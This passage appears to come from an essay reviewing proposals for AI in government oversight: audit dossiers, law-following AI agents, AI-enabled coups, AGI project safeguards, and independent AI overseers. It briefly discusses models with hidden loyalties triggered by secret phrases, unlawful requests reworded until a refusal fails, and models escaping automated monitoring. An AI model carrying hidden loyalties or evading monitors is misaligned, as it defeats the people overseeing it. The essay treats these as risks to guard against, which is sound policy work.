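Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, begins with an older problem he calls the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to deal with railways, pollution or medicines, but courts, Congress and the public struggle to follow what the experts do. American courts responded by checking whether agencies had kept a record, given reasons and followed procedure, often without judging whether the decision was right. He thinks AI could make it easier to review the decisions themselves. Congressional staff, for example, could ask an AI system which assumptions drive an agency's cost estimate and how the result changes under other assumptions.

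His plan requires a "Model and System Dossier" whenever an agency adopts an AI system that it will rely on to make rules or decide cases:

| Part of the dossier | What the agency would record |
|---|---|
| Role | What the system does, and whether officials review all, some or none of its output |
| Data | Where the data come from, and their known gaps |
| Performance | Error rates and consistency, with separate results for different groups |
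| Stress tests | How testers tried to make the system fail, and why the agency deployed it despite any weakness it could not fix |
| Monitoring | How the agency will notice that accuracy is falling, and what triggers a review |
| Explanations | What anyone can reconstruct about a single decision, and how reliable that is |
| Changes | Every retraining or adjustment, with the reason |
| Responsibility | Who owns the system and who can authorise changes |
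| Supplier | Audit rights, access to data and limits that trade secrets impose |

Much of this resembles what the White House budget office already asks for in M-25-21, but the dossier would have more legal force. It would be part of the official record of a decision, so someone who lost her disability benefit could argue in court that the agency had never tested the system properly. The performance section could have been useful in the Robodebt case, where a dossier would probably have given a judge the department's own evidence against averaging.

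The second part of the plan deals with model updates, which can change who gets a benefit even though nobody has changed the rules. Caputo would require the agency to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects whenever an update is "material". To judge whether it is, he suggests looking at the results, the factors that drive them, the effects on different groups and the model's design. If the update in effect amends a rule, the agency would have to follow the legal process for amending rules. Small updates would need only an entry in the change log.

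Agencies would have to check more than the overall refusal rate. Suppose the old and new models each refuse 800 of 2,000 test cases, but the new one refuses 150 people who used to qualify and accepts 150 others who didn't. The refusal rate is still 40%, yet the update has changed the result for 15% of the people. Running both versions on the same cases would easily reveal this.

Under the third part, "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests had missed. Agencies that skipped the audit would face more sceptical judges, which would give them a reason to pay for one.

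This makes the auditor's independence even more important. Robodebt's defenders used an ombudsman's weak report to deflect criticism, and under Caputo's plan a weak audit could also make the system harder to challenge in court. Caputo replies partly that judges would still decide what the law means. That should stop a calculation like Robodebt's, but it would help less if an auditor overlooked a high error rate that no claimant could afford to investigate.

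Caputo wants three layers of auditors. A unit within each agency would audit its systems, GAO and the IGs would check from outside that unit, and a central office would review the systems with the greatest effects. He admits that internal auditors may lack independence and that the outside ones need more technical staff. He suggests that the White House budget office, or the regulatory review office within it, serve as the central office. That is risky, given the budget office's disputes with the IGs' council and GAO. The central office could set common standards, but it would be safer for GAO to do the audits that courts rely on.

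Caputo also answers the objection that his proposal only adds paperwork. An agency can reuse one audit of a system across many decisions, and checking an answer often takes less work than producing it. He concedes that his proposal fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems. Nobody has tried the full plan, so it is unknown whether costs would rise that fast.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

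Audits usually find an abuse after it has happened. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse orders that would require them to break the law. Its authors worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever directs them and will break the law for that person.

Governments have always needed many people to carry out an unlawful programme, and some of them refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If software replaces those people, that check on the government is lost. An AI agent that refuses to delete evidence or cut off a critic's pension would restore part of it.

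The difficulty is deciding what is unlawful. Two departments insisted that Robodebt was legal, and Trump's budget office says the same about withholding money that Congress appropriated. An agent that relied on the government's lawyers to interpret the law would have gone along with both. Supporters can reply that the agent would still be useful because it would refuse clearly unlawful tasks, such as forging a court order. In disputed cases, it could pause and send the question to an official who must sign the decision.

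Refusals offer little protection if an official can keep trying. If an AI agent refuses an unlawful request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, an official who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. The agency should therefore automatically send its IG a record of refusals. Twenty refusals of similar requests from one account in an afternoon would be a good reason to open an investigation.

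### Coups and a government AGI project

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider the more extreme danger that a small group could use AI to seize power with little help from soldiers or officials. They worry about AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable AI. Their remedies include rules on how governments may use AI, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions.

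Sharing access would also help ordinary oversight, because an IG with a weak model may struggle to check an agency with a strong one. Auditing for hidden loyalties is much harder. A model could pass 10,000 ordinary tests and still contain a hidden loyalty triggered by a secret phrase known only to the person who planted it, so auditors would also need the training records and a list of everyone who could change the model.

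*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would happen if the US government took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive abilities. It takes no position on whether the government should do so. Drawing on expert interviews, it proposes a board that could approve or block the training of new models and any expansion of what a system is allowed to do. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage.

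Technical staff would have to report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also have to report whenever the computing power used in training grew by a set amount or a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to an alert system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time needed to get critical intelligence to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Employees who thought the project was unsafe could also start a formal dissent, which the project would have to resolve. Someone else would represent them so that they could stay anonymous.

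She wants Congress to give the board binding authority, but the legal obstacles have grown since she wrote. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the board's members if it sat within the executive branch. If Congress moved it outside that branch, then under *Bowsher* it probably could not give the project orders. A board that reported to Congress and could only investigate might keep its independence, but it could stop the project only by persuading Congress to act.

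Her reports on dangerous capabilities would go to the board, selected executive branch officials, the internal auditors and the risk team. If the danger came from the president or the project's leaders, all of these people might be unable or unwilling to act, so a few members of Congress from both parties who have security clearance should also receive copies. Secrecy is a concern, but Congress already oversees secret intelligence programmes.

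### Who controls the overseer

An AI overseer can lose its independence in the same ways as an IG, but with less public notice. Whoever controls the score at which a tool flags a case can raise it from 0.7 to 0.9, so that auditors see fewer cases. That change probably won't make the news, as firing an IG does.

The VA IG's technology plans involve many such choices. MeriTalk's *VA OIG Plans Hybrid AI Platform to Control Token Spending* describes a platform that would automatically choose a model for each task according to its cost, its complexity and the office's rules. Cheaper models could transcribe interviews, and more expensive ones could do specialised analysis. Many suppliers charge by the token, a unit of text. The office's chief information officer, Lance Jenkinson, said he didn't want a well-meaning developer to "burn a billion tokens spinning up six agents" and leave him with the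 bill. The platform was still a plan in October 2026.

Using a cheap model to transcribe audio and an expensive one to analyze it is a sensible way to control costs, but if the cheap model transcribes "we never checked" as "we newly checked", it would pass the mistake on to the expensive one. The office should record which model handled each piece of evidence and keep the original audio. Cutting the office's budget can also stop the analysis by leaving the office unable to pay for it.

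If the department's technology staff run the IG's copy of a tool, they might be able to see what inspectors ask it, or turn it off. The IG should therefore hold the contract, the settings and the administrator accounts, and keep a way to work without the tool. The IG would also need its own copy of the evidence, because even the best screening software would be useless to the Homeland Security IG while the department kept his office out of its databases.

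### When the overseer makes the same mistakes

An agency and its watchdog may buy AI from the same supplier, as the VA and its IG do with Copilot Chat. If they use the same model, the watchdog's checks may accept the same wrong answers. Suppose an agency's model makes 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions. A watchdog that misses 10% of them leaves 1,000 uncaught, but one that misses 60% because it uses the same model leaves 6,000.

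The 60% is an illustration, and an IG can measure the real figure. Her staff could collect 200 mistakes the agency's model has made and count how many the overseeing model catches. Invented mistakes would work less well because they may not be the kind that both models miss. Choosing an overseeing model from a different supplier will probably help, though the two suppliers may have trained their models on much of the same text. For fixed rules, such as an income limit, ordinary software that recalculates the result is a better check than another language model.

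There is also evidence from 2026 that advanced models can sometimes escape automated monitoring, so an AI overseer should not be the only check on an agent that can move money or change records.

Caputo replies to doubts about AI oversight that the alternative is often no review at all. Even an AI overseer that misses 60% of the mistakes finds 4,000, while an auditor who reads 300 random decisions can expect to find three. This is a strong argument for using AI to find cases for review, but it does not justify letting the AI clear the decisions it doesn't flag, because those may still be wrong.

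### Unanswered findings and fading skills

Better detection also gives agencies more findings to act on. VA OIG's *Recommendations* lists 565 open recommendations and 859 that were closed in the last year. At that pace, the VA would clear the open ones in about eight months, so it does act on most of what its IG recommends. But 15 have been open for more than five years, and a tool that finds problems faster will not make a reluctant department act on those.

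The 900 unlawful decisions in the screening example would outnumber the recommendations closed in a year. Correcting one benefit payment is usually easier than reforming a hospital, so the workloads are not directly comparable. Still, an IG would do better to combine 900 similar cases into one recommendation that the agency fix the cause and correct every affected case. She could then run the screening tool again after six months to see whether the agency had complied.

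Auditors may also lose skills they no longer practise. An inspector who has read hundreds of interviews learns to notice when a manager avoids a question, but a new colleague who has read only summaries may not learn to. If the tool then fails or somebody turns it off, the office could have few people who can do the work by hand.

Caputo is more concerned about officials who approve AI recommendations without thinking. He suggests checking how often they disagree with the system, looking for approvals that are too fast to be real reviews, and requiring written reasons in the most serious cases. An inspector general could apply the same checks to her own auditors. She could also have them do one inspection in ten without AI, which would keep them in practice and give her a comparison for the other nine.
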